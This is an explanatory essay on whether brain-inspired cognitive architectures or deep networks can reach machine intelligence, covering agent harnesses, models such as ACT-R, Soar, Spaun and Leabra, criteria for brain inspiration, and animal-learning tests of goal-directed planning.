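# Brain-inspired architectures and deep networks: which can reach machine intelligence, and how to test the claim fairly

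## What deep networks and cognitive models are, and what is in dispute

A deep network is a many-layered artificial neural network that learns its connection strengths from data. Today's chatbots, image recognisers and coding agents run on deep networks. A brain-inspired architecture takes its parts, or the way they interact, from a theory of how brains or human minds work. Some researchers and funders hold that brain-inspired architectures will plan and pursue goals better than deep networks, and will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do most tasks as well as a person) while deep networks will fall short of it. Others reply that deep networks already plan, or will with more training, and that copying the brain adds little.

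The two sides often argue past each other. "Deep network" can mean a model alone or a model with a lot of software around it, and "brains do it better" can mean several different things.

### How a deep network learns

A deep network consists of units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. "Deep" means only that there are many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple curve: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the offset and f the curve. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten scores, one for each digit.

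The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Engineers feed in an image of a 7 and compute a single number, the loss L, that measures how far the scores fall short of the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers to find how much a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After millions of examples, the network can read digits it has not seen before, though nobody wrote a rule for what a 7 looks like.

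A language model is a deep network that learns in this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Most then go through further training, much of it by reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, and its surroundings return a new situation and sometimes a reward, but not the right answer. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It usually aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. It is hard to work out which earlier actions led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. If a game gives one point for opening a door, and the player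 picked up the key two hundred moves earlier, the learning process has to connect the two. Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the programme statement of an institute that funds brain-inspired AI, lists this among its open research problems.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text, outputs text and stops. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a harness, which is software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and gives it tools. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a harness needs a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what text the model receives; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

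Suppose the task is to find out why a program crashes. The harness sends the model the task and a list of commands it may use. The model outputs a request to run the program. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the text and sends all of the text back to the model. The next output might be a request to open a file. This repeats, for hundreds of rounds if necessary, until the model outputs a message that the task is done or the harness reaches a limit. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent learns during the task is stored in that text and in files. The text has a maximum length, called the context window. This is why *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system for giving the model, at every step, all the context it needs and nothing misleading.

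An agent's score can depend on its harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the model does all the reasoning, while the harness executes, stores and passes messages. An experiment by Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, suggests that the division is less clear. They ran one small OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long tasks that an agent must do by typing commands into a computer. The model succeeded on 36% of tasks inside a harness written as ordinary program code. When they rewrote the same strategy as a short document and gave it to the model as instructions inside a general-purpose coding harness, it succeeded on 57%. The gap overstates the usual effect, since an automated search had tuned the code version for a different company's model. On OSWorld, a test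 of using desktop software, all versions scored between 46% and 48%. Still, the 21-point difference on Terminal-Bench arose with no change to the model's weights, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a score as a fact about deep networks.

One also can't isolate a model's own abilities simply by removing its harness. Laboratories now train their leading models with particular harnesses, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), and as models improve, they take over work that once needed outside software. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) similarly notes that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that those assumptions become outdated.

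### Models of the human mind

A model of human cognition is a theory of some part of thinking, stated precisely enough to run on a computer. Given a task from an experiment with people, it should make roughly the same mistakes as they did and take roughly as long. A cognitive architecture applies the same idea to the whole mind. Its memories, processes and control rules stay the same from task to task, while the knowledge in it changes. In *Cognitive Architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers compare it to a building, where the rooms stay fixed and the furniture moves.

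ACT-R, in development since the late 1970s, is the standard symbolic example. It is symbolic because its knowledge consists of separate facts and if-then rules that a person can read. Different modules handle vision, movement, goals and memory for facts, and each has a buffer, a small slot that holds one item at a time. When an ACT-R model is asked for the sum of three and four, the goal buffer holds the problem. A rule whose "if" part matches (there is a sum to do and no answer yet) sends a request to the memory for facts. Memory returns "3 + 4 = 7", more readily if that fact has been used recently and often. A second rule matches the new contents of the buffers and sends a command to the module that moves the hand.

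Often several rules match at once. In the version of ACT-R that Langley and colleagues describe, each matching rule then gets a utility, U = P × G − C, where P is the rule's chance of success, G is the value of the goal and C is the time the rule is expected to take. If the goal is worth 20, a slow rule that works 90% of the time and has a C of 4 scores 14, while a quick rule that works 60% of the time and has a C of 1 scores 11. ACT-R adds a little random noise to the scores before picking the highest, so it sometimes picks the lower-scoring rule. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that one such step takes about 50 milliseconds when the aim is to model people. There is no planning module, and on Laird's account planning and other complex thought come from long sequences of these steps.

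ACT-R's builders judge it mainly by how well it fits human reaction times and error rates. Soar, whose development began in the early 1980s, has similar parts but a different purpose. Laird, one of its creators, says its main goal is to build capable AI agents and its second is to model people, and that ACT-R's priorities are the reverse. The difference shows in working memory, which ACT-R confines to its buffers and Soar leaves unlimited in size. Soar's approach makes it easier to build a complex agent but harder to reproduce how people lose track of things. When Soar's rules can't settle on a next step, it opens a subgoal to work out what to do, then stores the result as a new rule so it can avoid the same impasse later. Its best-known agents flew simulated fighter aircraft in military training exercises.

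Spaun, by contrast, starts with neurons. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published it in 2012. It simulates about 2.5 million neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real ones do and are grouped to represent particular brain areas. Spaun takes in images of digits and symbols and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It does eight tasks, including copying a digit, counting and recalling a list, without changes to the model between tasks. Like people, it recalls the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. The tasks were modest as engineering even in 2012, but Spaun was interesting because one set of brain-like parts did all eight.

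A cognitive model is meant to behave like a person, so one that never forgets or makes mistakes has failed, however high it scores. Evidence that a model behaves like a person is not evidence that it is skilled at a task, and the claim that an architecture can reach machine intelligence requires evidence of skill.

The two camps are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares Soar's memories and decision loop with those of language-model agents, and *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces, mechanism by mechanism, how the agents descend from the architectures. A harness that gives a language model notes, tools and a control loop looks much like Soar with the model in place of its rules.

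### How the two lines parted, and who pays for the claim now

Both lines of research are decades old. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned by adjusting its weights. From the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon instead wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) traces the cognitive architecture Soar back to that work. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, but neural networks remained unpopular for years. Langley and colleagues left them out of their 2009 survey of cognitive architectures because none had shown enough breadth. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which drew money and researchers to the field. Engineering soon drew less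 and less on neuroscience, as the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo describes in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). Interest in reconnecting the two fields has since revived under the name NeuroAI. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), the neuroscientist suggests that studying how brains develop could improve the way engineers train machines.

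Brain-inspired AI now has substantial funding. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that the Astera Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, has committed over $1 billion across ten years to brain-inspired AGI research. Flourish, a company that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon started with a former Amazon executive, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. It is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory to study cortical columns, repeated structures of neurons that may be basic to how the brain processes information. Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute* (2021) describes an older, more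 academic commitment of $500 million over 15 years, which funds research on the border of neuroscience and AI without assuming that brain-inspired architectures can reach machine intelligence.

### Three claims that sound like one

What these backers are betting on comes in three strengths.

1. **Impossibility.** Deep networks cannot do some of what brains do, however large they grow and however long they train.
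2. **Efficiency.** Deep networks can do it, but they need far more data or energy.
3. **Better bet.** Whatever deep networks turn out to be capable of, the next advance is likelier to come from money spent on brain-inspired designs than from the same money spent on more scale.

You can accept any one of these and reject the others, and each answers to different evidence.

Brains are networks of neurons too, so the impossibility claim has to concern a particular kind of network, trained in a particular way. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. The claim must therefore be about what training will find, or about what a network with frozen weights can't do, such as keep learning for life. McCaleb comes close to making this claim. Current AI systems,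 McCaleb wrote in February 2026, "can't handle long-range planning" that requires coherent goals over complex sequences of actions, and can't learn continuously from experience as humans do. These are limits of present systems, and they imply impossibility only if more scale won't remove them. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes profile, reports that McCaleb and Dileep George, who leads the AGI work, doubt that scaling transformers will produce AGI.

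A single deep network with no part borrowed from the brain would refute the impossibility claim if it did the supposedly impossible thing on problems unlike those in its training. Failures can't establish the claim, because the next network might succeed. The bluntest version of the claim already looks doubtful for planning, which means choosing actions by first working out their consequences. The small model of Pan and colleagues succeeded more than half the time on some tasks, and those tasks take long sequences of commands to finish. A defender can answer that the harness did the part that matters, or that finishing a long task doesn't prove that any planning took place. Both replies are serious, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are right.

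Astera's programme statement says that today's models will keep advancing but are "dramatically inefficient" compared with the brain. A commentary in Fortune (2023) puts the adult brain's power at about 20 watts. According to Deutscher's report, Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare the running power of a chip with that of a brain. The useful comparison is energy per finished task, since a chip may finish some tasks far sooner than a person or serve many people at once.

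Efficiency also includes data use, and the usual point is that people learn from a handful of examples while networks need masses of them. A deep network would count against the claim if it learned an unfamiliar task to human level with as little experience or energy as a person needs, with a fair account of what each brought to the task beforehand. Even if the claim holds today, the remedy need not come from neuroscience. Flapping Airplanes, a research lab that wants to train AI on less data and computing power, has been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

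The better-bet claim is about where to spend additional research money. McCaleb argues that brain-inspired work is "underexplored relative to its potential", and that the concentration on transformers risks confining the field to a small part of the range of possible designs. This could be right even if transformers can do everything, since another team scaling them may add very little when so many already do. The claim supports funding some brain-inspired work, but does little to show that half the field should switch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that AGI will take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than one big one. That counts against the idea that the field must start over, but some of those breakthroughs could come from neuroscience.

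This claim is a bet that no single failure can refute, so the evidence against it has to be a record of results over time. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and Astera's commitment runs for ten. The bet will have been a poor one if those dates pass and no part taken from the brain has improved a system over an equally well-funded conventional rival, in tests where removing the part makes the gain disappear. Conventional deep networks will also have improved by then, so the rival has to be the best one available at that date rather than a 2026 transformer.

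## What makes an architecture brain-inspired

Almost any AI system can be linked to brain research. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) counts neural networks, reinforcement learning and pruning (deleting a network's least important weights) as brain-inspired ideas. By that standard every chatbot is brain-inspired, and the term no longer separates brain-inspired architectures from other deep networks. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, warns that applying the term to any neural network with a distant link to biology may encourage "a sort of laziness" about using neuroscience where it would help.

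The dispute needs a narrower definition of "brain-inspired". A system's success is evidence for copying the brain only if that success depends on something its builders took from the brain. If a robot with a brain-like vision system and ordinary route-finding software wins a navigation contest, but would also have won with standard vision software, its win is not evidence for copying the brain.

Without this condition the claim is very hard to refute. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build neuroscience into AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect how little we understand of the brain's computations. That may well be true, but anyone who credits the brain with the successes and blames immature neuroscience for the failures has a theory that no experiment can count against. Brad Aimone, who works on brain-like computing at Sandia National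 Laboratories, similarly complains in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that for too long people could find some justification in the brain's complexity for their "toy ideas of how cognition works". Aimone thinks that complete wiring diagrams and better recordings of neural activity now let researchers reject the bad ideas.

### Functions, algorithms and circuits

A system can resemble a brain in its functions, its algorithm or its circuitry. These roughly correspond to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) describes the computational level as the task the brain is trying to solve, the algorithmic level as the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level as how its physical parts carry out the procedure.

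People can hold a phone number in mind while they look for a pen. A system has *functional likeness* for this ability if some part of it does the same job. The notes file in a language model's harness qualifies, and so does a variable in any computer program.

*Algorithmic likeness* requires the part to work the way the brain's version seems to work. O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd (2015), in *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture*, point out that a short-term memory must hold its contents steady against distraction but replace them quickly when something important arrives. No fixed setting does both well. Their solution is a gate that stays shut until a "Go" signal opens it. The system learns when to open the gate from reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward.

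*Circuit likeness* requires the physical parts to match as well. In O'Reilly and colleagues' account, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, hold the phone number by continuing to fire. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, open the gate via a loop through the thalamus. Bursts of the chemical dopamine carry the prediction error.

An architecture's likeness to the brain doesn't show that the idea came from the brain. The LSTM, a 1997 recurrent network (one that feeds its own earlier state back into itself), also learns when to keep its contents and when to replace them, and *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) describes its gating as the same function. But its inventors added gates to solve an engineering problem, the fading of training signals over long sequences, so the LSTM has some algorithmic likeness to the brain that owes little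 to the brain itself.

Functional similarity to the brain is the easiest kind to achieve and the weakest evidence that the brain inspired an architecture, because the task often requires it. A good chess program looks ahead, evaluates positions and stores the ones it has already examined, but its programmers didn't need neuroscience to see that it should do these things.

Circuit likeness has the opposite problem, since a brain has far more detail than anyone could copy, and much of it may not matter. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) separates the biological details that constrain which algorithms a brain could run from those that only help it run them. It compares the second kind to the way manufacturers add impurities to silicon, which is vital to a computer chip but doesn't limit which programs the chip can run. Copying such details makes a system look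 more like a brain without making it work better.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because a network's connections are both the machine and a large part of the procedure it runs. Allen Newell and John Anderson, two founders of cognitive architectures, each argued for separating the algorithm from the architecture that runs it. So it makes more sense to ask how much, and in what respect, a particular part resembles the brain than to classify whole systems.

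### Three goals, and why progress on one need not carry over

The kinds of likeness describe how a system works, but researchers also differ over what they want from it. Momennejad distinguishes three goals: human-like behaviour, neural plausibility (a match with how brains do it) and solving an engineering problem. Momennejad argues that progress on one often doesn't lead to progress on the others, although many people in the field assume it eventually will, and that confusing the three can slow progress on all of them.

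Chess programs that play far better than any person satisfy the engineering goal, but when researchers showed one such program's moves to expert players, the experts did not find them human-like. In unpublished follow-up work, teaching people the program's sequences did not improve their play. In a video-game experiment, two deep-network agents earned about the same average reward for finding their way around a 3D world, but people who watched pairs of recordings judged one agent more human-like than the other. Neither agent passed for a human player.

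A neurally plausible network can also behave differently from people. Researchers have used the upper layers of convolutional networks, which are deep networks for recognising images, to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. Yet noise too faint for a person to notice can make the same networks misclassify an image. Some networks trained to resist such noise err in the opposite direction and resist images that do fool people.

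*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for these mismatches, which is that many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Training that rewards only the score doesn't favour the brain's process over the others. Adding biological detail also has drawbacks. Very detailed neuron models run too slowly, O'Reilly and colleagues note, to simulate the long course of learning in a large network, and they don't solve complex tasks like recognising objects. Spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses as Spaun's do, are more biologically plausible than ordinary ones but often predict behaviour and brain activity less well.

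Feather and colleagues complain that their field has no clear criteria for calling a model "brain-like", and they propose one. Their test uses a measure of distance between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. It applies this measure to every pair of individual brains, and then to the model and each brain. The model passes if its distances from the brains come from the same distribution as the brains' distances from each other. On some standard data from the object-recognition area of the monkey cortex, the best models already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex, they fall far short.

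This is a good test of a brain model, but it doesn't test whether copying brains produces capable machines. A model could pass it for the visual cortex without being able to plan, and a superhuman planner would fail it on behaviour alone because its abilities would distinguish it from a human.

The goals do sometimes advance together, but each case has to be checked. Feather and colleagues report that the largest gains in predicting neural activity came from engineering advances, such as networks trained to classify photographs, which did better than hand-built models of the visual cortex. Adding training images, however, improves the match with human behaviour but does not seem to be enough to improve the match with neurons.

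### Where existing systems fall

**Soar and ACT-R** take their memories and control cycles from psychology. Soar runs symbolic rules in ordinary computer code, with nothing modeled on neurons. ACT-R's developers link the step that picks the next rule to the basal ganglia, but ACT-R also computes with symbols. Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, judge both to be "far from biologically grounded intelligence". If either succeeded, that would support a theory of the mind more than a theory of the brain.

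**Leabra** starts from simulated neurons and builds up to a model of the whole mind. O'Reilly and colleagues derived its learning rule from a detailed simulation of how synapses (the connections between neurons) change, fitting the results with a simple function that captured about 80% of the variation. The main part of the rule compares the network's activity once it has settled into an expectation with its activity when the actual outcome arrives. The change in a connection is roughly Δw ∝ (x·y at outcome) − (x·y at expectation), where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. This weakens connections that supported a wrong expectation and strengthens those that support the true outcome. Unlike backpropagation, the rule needs only information available at the connection itself.

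Leabra also follows the brain's division of labour. The rear part of its cortex learns slowly, with about 15–25% of units active at a time, so that memories overlap and general patterns emerge. Its hippocampus, the structure that stores particular events, keeps far fewer units active. If each unit has a 1% chance of being active, it has a one in ten thousand chance (0.01 × 0.01) of taking part in two unrelated memories, so new memories rarely overwrite old ones. Most of what Leabra leaves out is fine detail. It usually replaces individual pulses with average firing rates, and the neurons that inhibit others with a quick sorting procedure.

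**Spaun** copies more of how the brain operates and less of how it learns. It has pulsing neurons, named brain areas and a model of the basal ganglia that switches the flow of information between those areas as the task demands. But *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) reports that the team set the connection weights mainly with efficient optimisation methods, though a biologically plausible rule could learn them. Weights change during only one of the eight tasks, and Spaun can't learn a completely new task. O'Reilly and colleagues criticise the underlying method as an engineering process with no counterpart in how people learn from experience. Spaun scored 88% on a simplified pattern-completion test on which people average 89%. This is good evidence that brain-like parts can do such a task, but much weaker evidence about how a brain acquires the ability.

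**Hierarchical Temporal Memory** comes from Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta to develop a theory of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The system arranges its cells in columns and keeps only about 2% of the columns active. Each cell has many branches that learn to recognise patterns of activity elsewhere. When a branch recognises its pattern, the cell becomes ready to fire, which serves as a prediction of the next input. The system has no reward system and nothing like the basal ganglia, and it treats pulses as simply on or off. People have used it mostly to predict sequences and spot anomalies in streams of data, so it is only indirectly relevant to planning.

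**Active inference** is based on a claim about what the brain is for. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that perception and action both reduce one quantity, variational free energy: F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]. Here o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden state of the world, p is the agent's model of how o and s occur together, q is its current belief about s, and E_q is the average over that belief. F is low when the belief explains the observation well. To choose an action, the agent estimates the expected free energy of each course of action and prefers the lowest. This favours actions that bring about outcomes it wants and reduce its uncertainty.

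Friston and colleagues have also suggested which neurons might do the calculation, but most working versions, including the game-playing system AXIOM, use ordinary probability calculations and don't simulate neurons. At this level of abstraction, brain theories and conventional engineering are hard to tell apart. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) lists Friston's theory and a deep-network design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun as similar hierarchical approaches to human-like intelligence. A win by an active-inference agent would support Friston's theory if an ordinary planner with the same world model did worse.

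### Hard cases

Arakawa describes a model by Stewart and Eliasmith that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The model has spiking neurons and separate modules for the visual cortex, motor cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. However, Stewart and Eliasmith wrote the solving procedure by hand and gave the model the state of the puzzle as symbols, and the model follows a fixed recipe with no search. Its success shows that this brain-like circuitry can carry out a plan, but leaves open whether it could find one.

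The **convolutional network** has one of the strongest historical links to neuroscience of any AI architecture. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to a feature, such as an edge, in one small patch of the visual field, while others respond to it across a somewhat wider area. Momennejad traces a line from this finding to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, an explicit attempt to model those cells, and then to the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

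A convolutional network takes two ideas from the brain. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and layers build larger features from smaller ones. Connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to a layer of the same size takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, while a single 5-by-5 filter that slides over the image needs 25. But using the same weights at every position is an engineering shortcut, since real neurons can't copy their connections from one another. Backpropagation wasn't taken from the brain either.

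Convolutional networks count as brain-inspired because of their local patches and their hierarchy. The effect of removing these features depends on the amount of training data. In 2020, Google researchers applied a nearly standard transformer to images. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions. So the features taken from the visual cortex made learning more efficient but weren't necessary for the result. This fits the efficiency claim and counts against the impossibility claim, at least for recognising images.

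With **experience replay**, an agent learning a game stores each experience (the situation, its action, the reward and what came next) and learns from random samples of the store as well as from the latest moment. The agent can use each experience many times, and the random sampling breaks up runs of nearly identical frames that would otherwise push the weights in one direction. DeepMind used replay in the Atari-playing agent it published in *Nature* in 2015. When its researchers removed replay, the agent's score on Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

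Replay clearly matters, and animals do something similar. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus fire again in sequences from its earlier movements. But Momennejad reports that a computer scientist coined the term in 1992 and that cognitive neuroscientists adopted it a few years later. Replay is therefore better evidence that engineers and evolution reached a similar solution than that engineers need to study brains. Momennejad also describes later research in which experiments on people inspired a test of how well game-playing agents adapt when a reward moves. The agents failed the test, and changing how they used replay helped. A defender of neuroscience can fairly claim some credit for that improvement.

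Some recurrent networks, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, have a slowly updated module labelled "planner" and a quickly updated one labelled "worker". Such a network can still count as brain-inspired if it is trained by gradient descent, because the claim is about its architecture, and convolutional networks are trained the same way. But the labels can mislead, because training adjusts both modules to reduce one loss, and nothing guarantees that the slow one forms anything like a plan. The two speeds are borrowed from the brain if the designers cite evidence that activity changes more slowly in some areas of the cortex than in others. To show that having two speeds matters, they would have to outperform a network with the same size and training but only one speed. To show that the slow module plans, they would also have to disturb its state midway and find that the worker starts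 pursuing a different subgoal.

A team of language models named after brain regions is also open to suspicion. In the Modular Agentic Planner, roughly speaking, one instance of the model is instructed to propose moves, another to look for errors, and a third to judge the resulting position. These roles resemble brain functions, but the names add nothing to the resemblance. If replacing "anterior cingulate cortex" in an instruction with "error checker" leaves the score unchanged, the name did not affect performance. The division of labour may still come from neuroscience, but someone who knew nothing about the brain could also have suggested it.

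The brain's wiring would be a more distinctive feature to borrow. Arakawa's map of the areas involved in planning shows few strong connections between prefrontal areas, so two of them would usually have to communicate through another area connected to both. Researchers can check whether a team of models connected this way does better than one in which every model reads every other model's messages.

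### A usable criterion

These cases suggest asking anyone who calls a system brain-inspired to name the mechanism, cite the neuroscience for it, and say what would change if you removed the mechanism.

The named mechanism has to be specific enough for two engineers to build the same thing from the description. "A gate on short-term memory that opens only on a signal learned from reward prediction errors" meets this standard, but "it has a prefrontal cortex" does not.

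A claim of brain inspiration should rest on a neuroscience finding that could have turned out differently and that shaped the design. Specifying which kind of similarity the finding supports also helps. Evidence that damage to a brain area impairs planning is a reason to copy that function, but it gives little guidance on which algorithm to copy. If the designers cited the neuroscience only afterwards, the similarity may still be real, as with replay, but the neuroscience did not inspire the design.

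Before running the experiment, researchers should predict as specifically as possible what removing the mechanism will do, for example that the system will need more training, fail on longer problems, or forget earlier tasks. They should also say what will replace the mechanism, since almost any system gets worse when a part is deleted without a replacement.

For example, Leabra's limit on how many units in a layer may be active at once is a precise mechanism based on the competition that inhibitory neurons create in the cortex. O'Reilly and colleagues say this limit is one of the architecture's most important features for generalising to new situations, perhaps more important than the learning rule. Training the same network with and without the limit would test this claim. A tougher test would replace the limit with softmax, a standard formula that also makes units compete by forcing their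 activities to add up to one. O'Reilly and colleagues expect softmax to generalise worse because they think it tends to concentrate activity in too few units. If softmax did just as well, the benefit would come from competition in general, which conventional networks already have.

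## What planning and goal-directed behaviour are, in brains and machines

The term "planning" needs as much care as "brain-inspired", because a system can do well on a planning task without planning, as Stewart and Eliasmith's hand-written Tower of Hanoi model did. A program that has memorised every route through a maze can do as well on those routes as one that works each route out. We therefore can't tell from a good score alone whether a system chose its actions by working out their consequences.

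Researchers studying animal learning ran into this problem with rats. One rat may press a lever because it wants the food that pressing brings, and another because it has pressed the lever many times in the same box. Both get fed, so an observer can't tell which reason applies to which rat until something changes.

### The definition and its two tests

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine defined goal-directed action by how it responds to change. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds both to changes in the causal link between the action and its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences.

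This definition is stricter than everyday usage. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* gives worms that navigate chemical gradients as an example of purposeful behaviour. Following a gradient is useful to a worm, but we can't tell whether it is goal-directed in the strict sense without changing what the worm gets for it.

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal's actions depend on how much it currently values their outcomes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for a sugar solution. The experimenter then lets the rat have its fill of one of the two foods and offers it both the lever and the chain. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, explains that researchers usually deliver no food during this last step. If pellets kept arriving,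 any animal could learn by trial and error that it no longer wanted them. Without food, a rat that has had its fill of pellets and avoids the lever must have combined what it knows about the lever with what it now wants.

*Contingency degradation* tests whether an animal responds to the causal link between its action and the outcome. Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.8 when it presses a lever and none when it doesn't. The experimenter then gives free pellets when the rat hasn't pressed, raising their probability until it also reaches 0.8. Pressing no longer changes the chance of food, since p(food | press) − p(food | no press) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and a goal-directed rat stops pressing. If free pellets become more likely still, pressing lowers its chance of food, and the rat stops even sooner.

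*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes experiments in which moderately trained animals responded to devaluation and heavily trained ones did not. Psychologists call the heavily trained action a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger it whatever the animal currently wants. But Balleine and Dezfouli report that even heavily trained rats soon stop pressing if each press actually delivers the food they have come to dislike.

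Failing the tests doesn't prove that an action is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may fail because it is confused, has forgotten what the lever does, or can't connect that knowledge with its wants. A failure also means only that researchers detected no difference between two groups, which can easily happen in a small or noisy experiment.

### The lever and the chain

A numerical example shows why one kind of learner passes the devaluation test and another fails it. Suppose the lever gives food with probability 0.8, the chain gives sugar water with probability 0.5, and each reward is worth 1 to the rat.

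A learner can cope with this by storing one number for each action, its running estimate of the reward that the action brings. After each try it moves the number a little towards what it just received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With α = 0.1, the first rewarded press raises the lever's value from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. After hundreds of tries, the lever's value fluctuates around 0.8 and the chain's around 0.5, so the learner prefers the lever. This is model-free learning, because the learner has no model of what its actions lead to.

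When the reward comes several steps later, the learner uses the stored value of the next situation as a stand-in for the rewards still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that short bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons resemble this error, which is why many neuroscientists think the brain learns partly in this way.

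Now the rat eats pellets until it is full, so food is worth 0. The stored values are still 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 for the chain, so the learner keeps pressing the lever, because it has no record that the 0.8 came from food. If each press delivered a worthless pellet, the lever's value would shrink by a tenth per press and fall below 0.5 only after five presses.

A learner with a world model stores the probability of each outcome separately from its value. It has learned that the lever gives food with probability 0.8 and the chain gives sugar with probability 0.5, and when it has to choose, it looks up what food and sugar are worth. Before the meal, the lever is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the chain 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After the meal, food is worth 0, so the lever's value falls to 0.8 × 0 = 0 while the chain's stays at 0.5, and the learner switches to the chain on its first choice.

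This is model-based choice, and the general formula covers any number of steps:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, the sum runs over all the situations it might lead to, and "max" picks the best action a′ available in each. The right-hand side contains Q again, so the learner has to repeat the calculation for each next situation, and for each one after that. Planning means working out these consequences, and learners store values to avoid the computation it takes.

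The same test works on machines. A tester could train a game-playing agent to collect coins, let it learn that each coin now takes away a point, and see whether it avoids coins on its first move. Avoiding them only after a few losses would show just that it learns from feedback. The tester would also have to check that the agent had learned the new rule, because an agent that hadn't, like a confused rat, might keep collecting coins for reasons other than habit.

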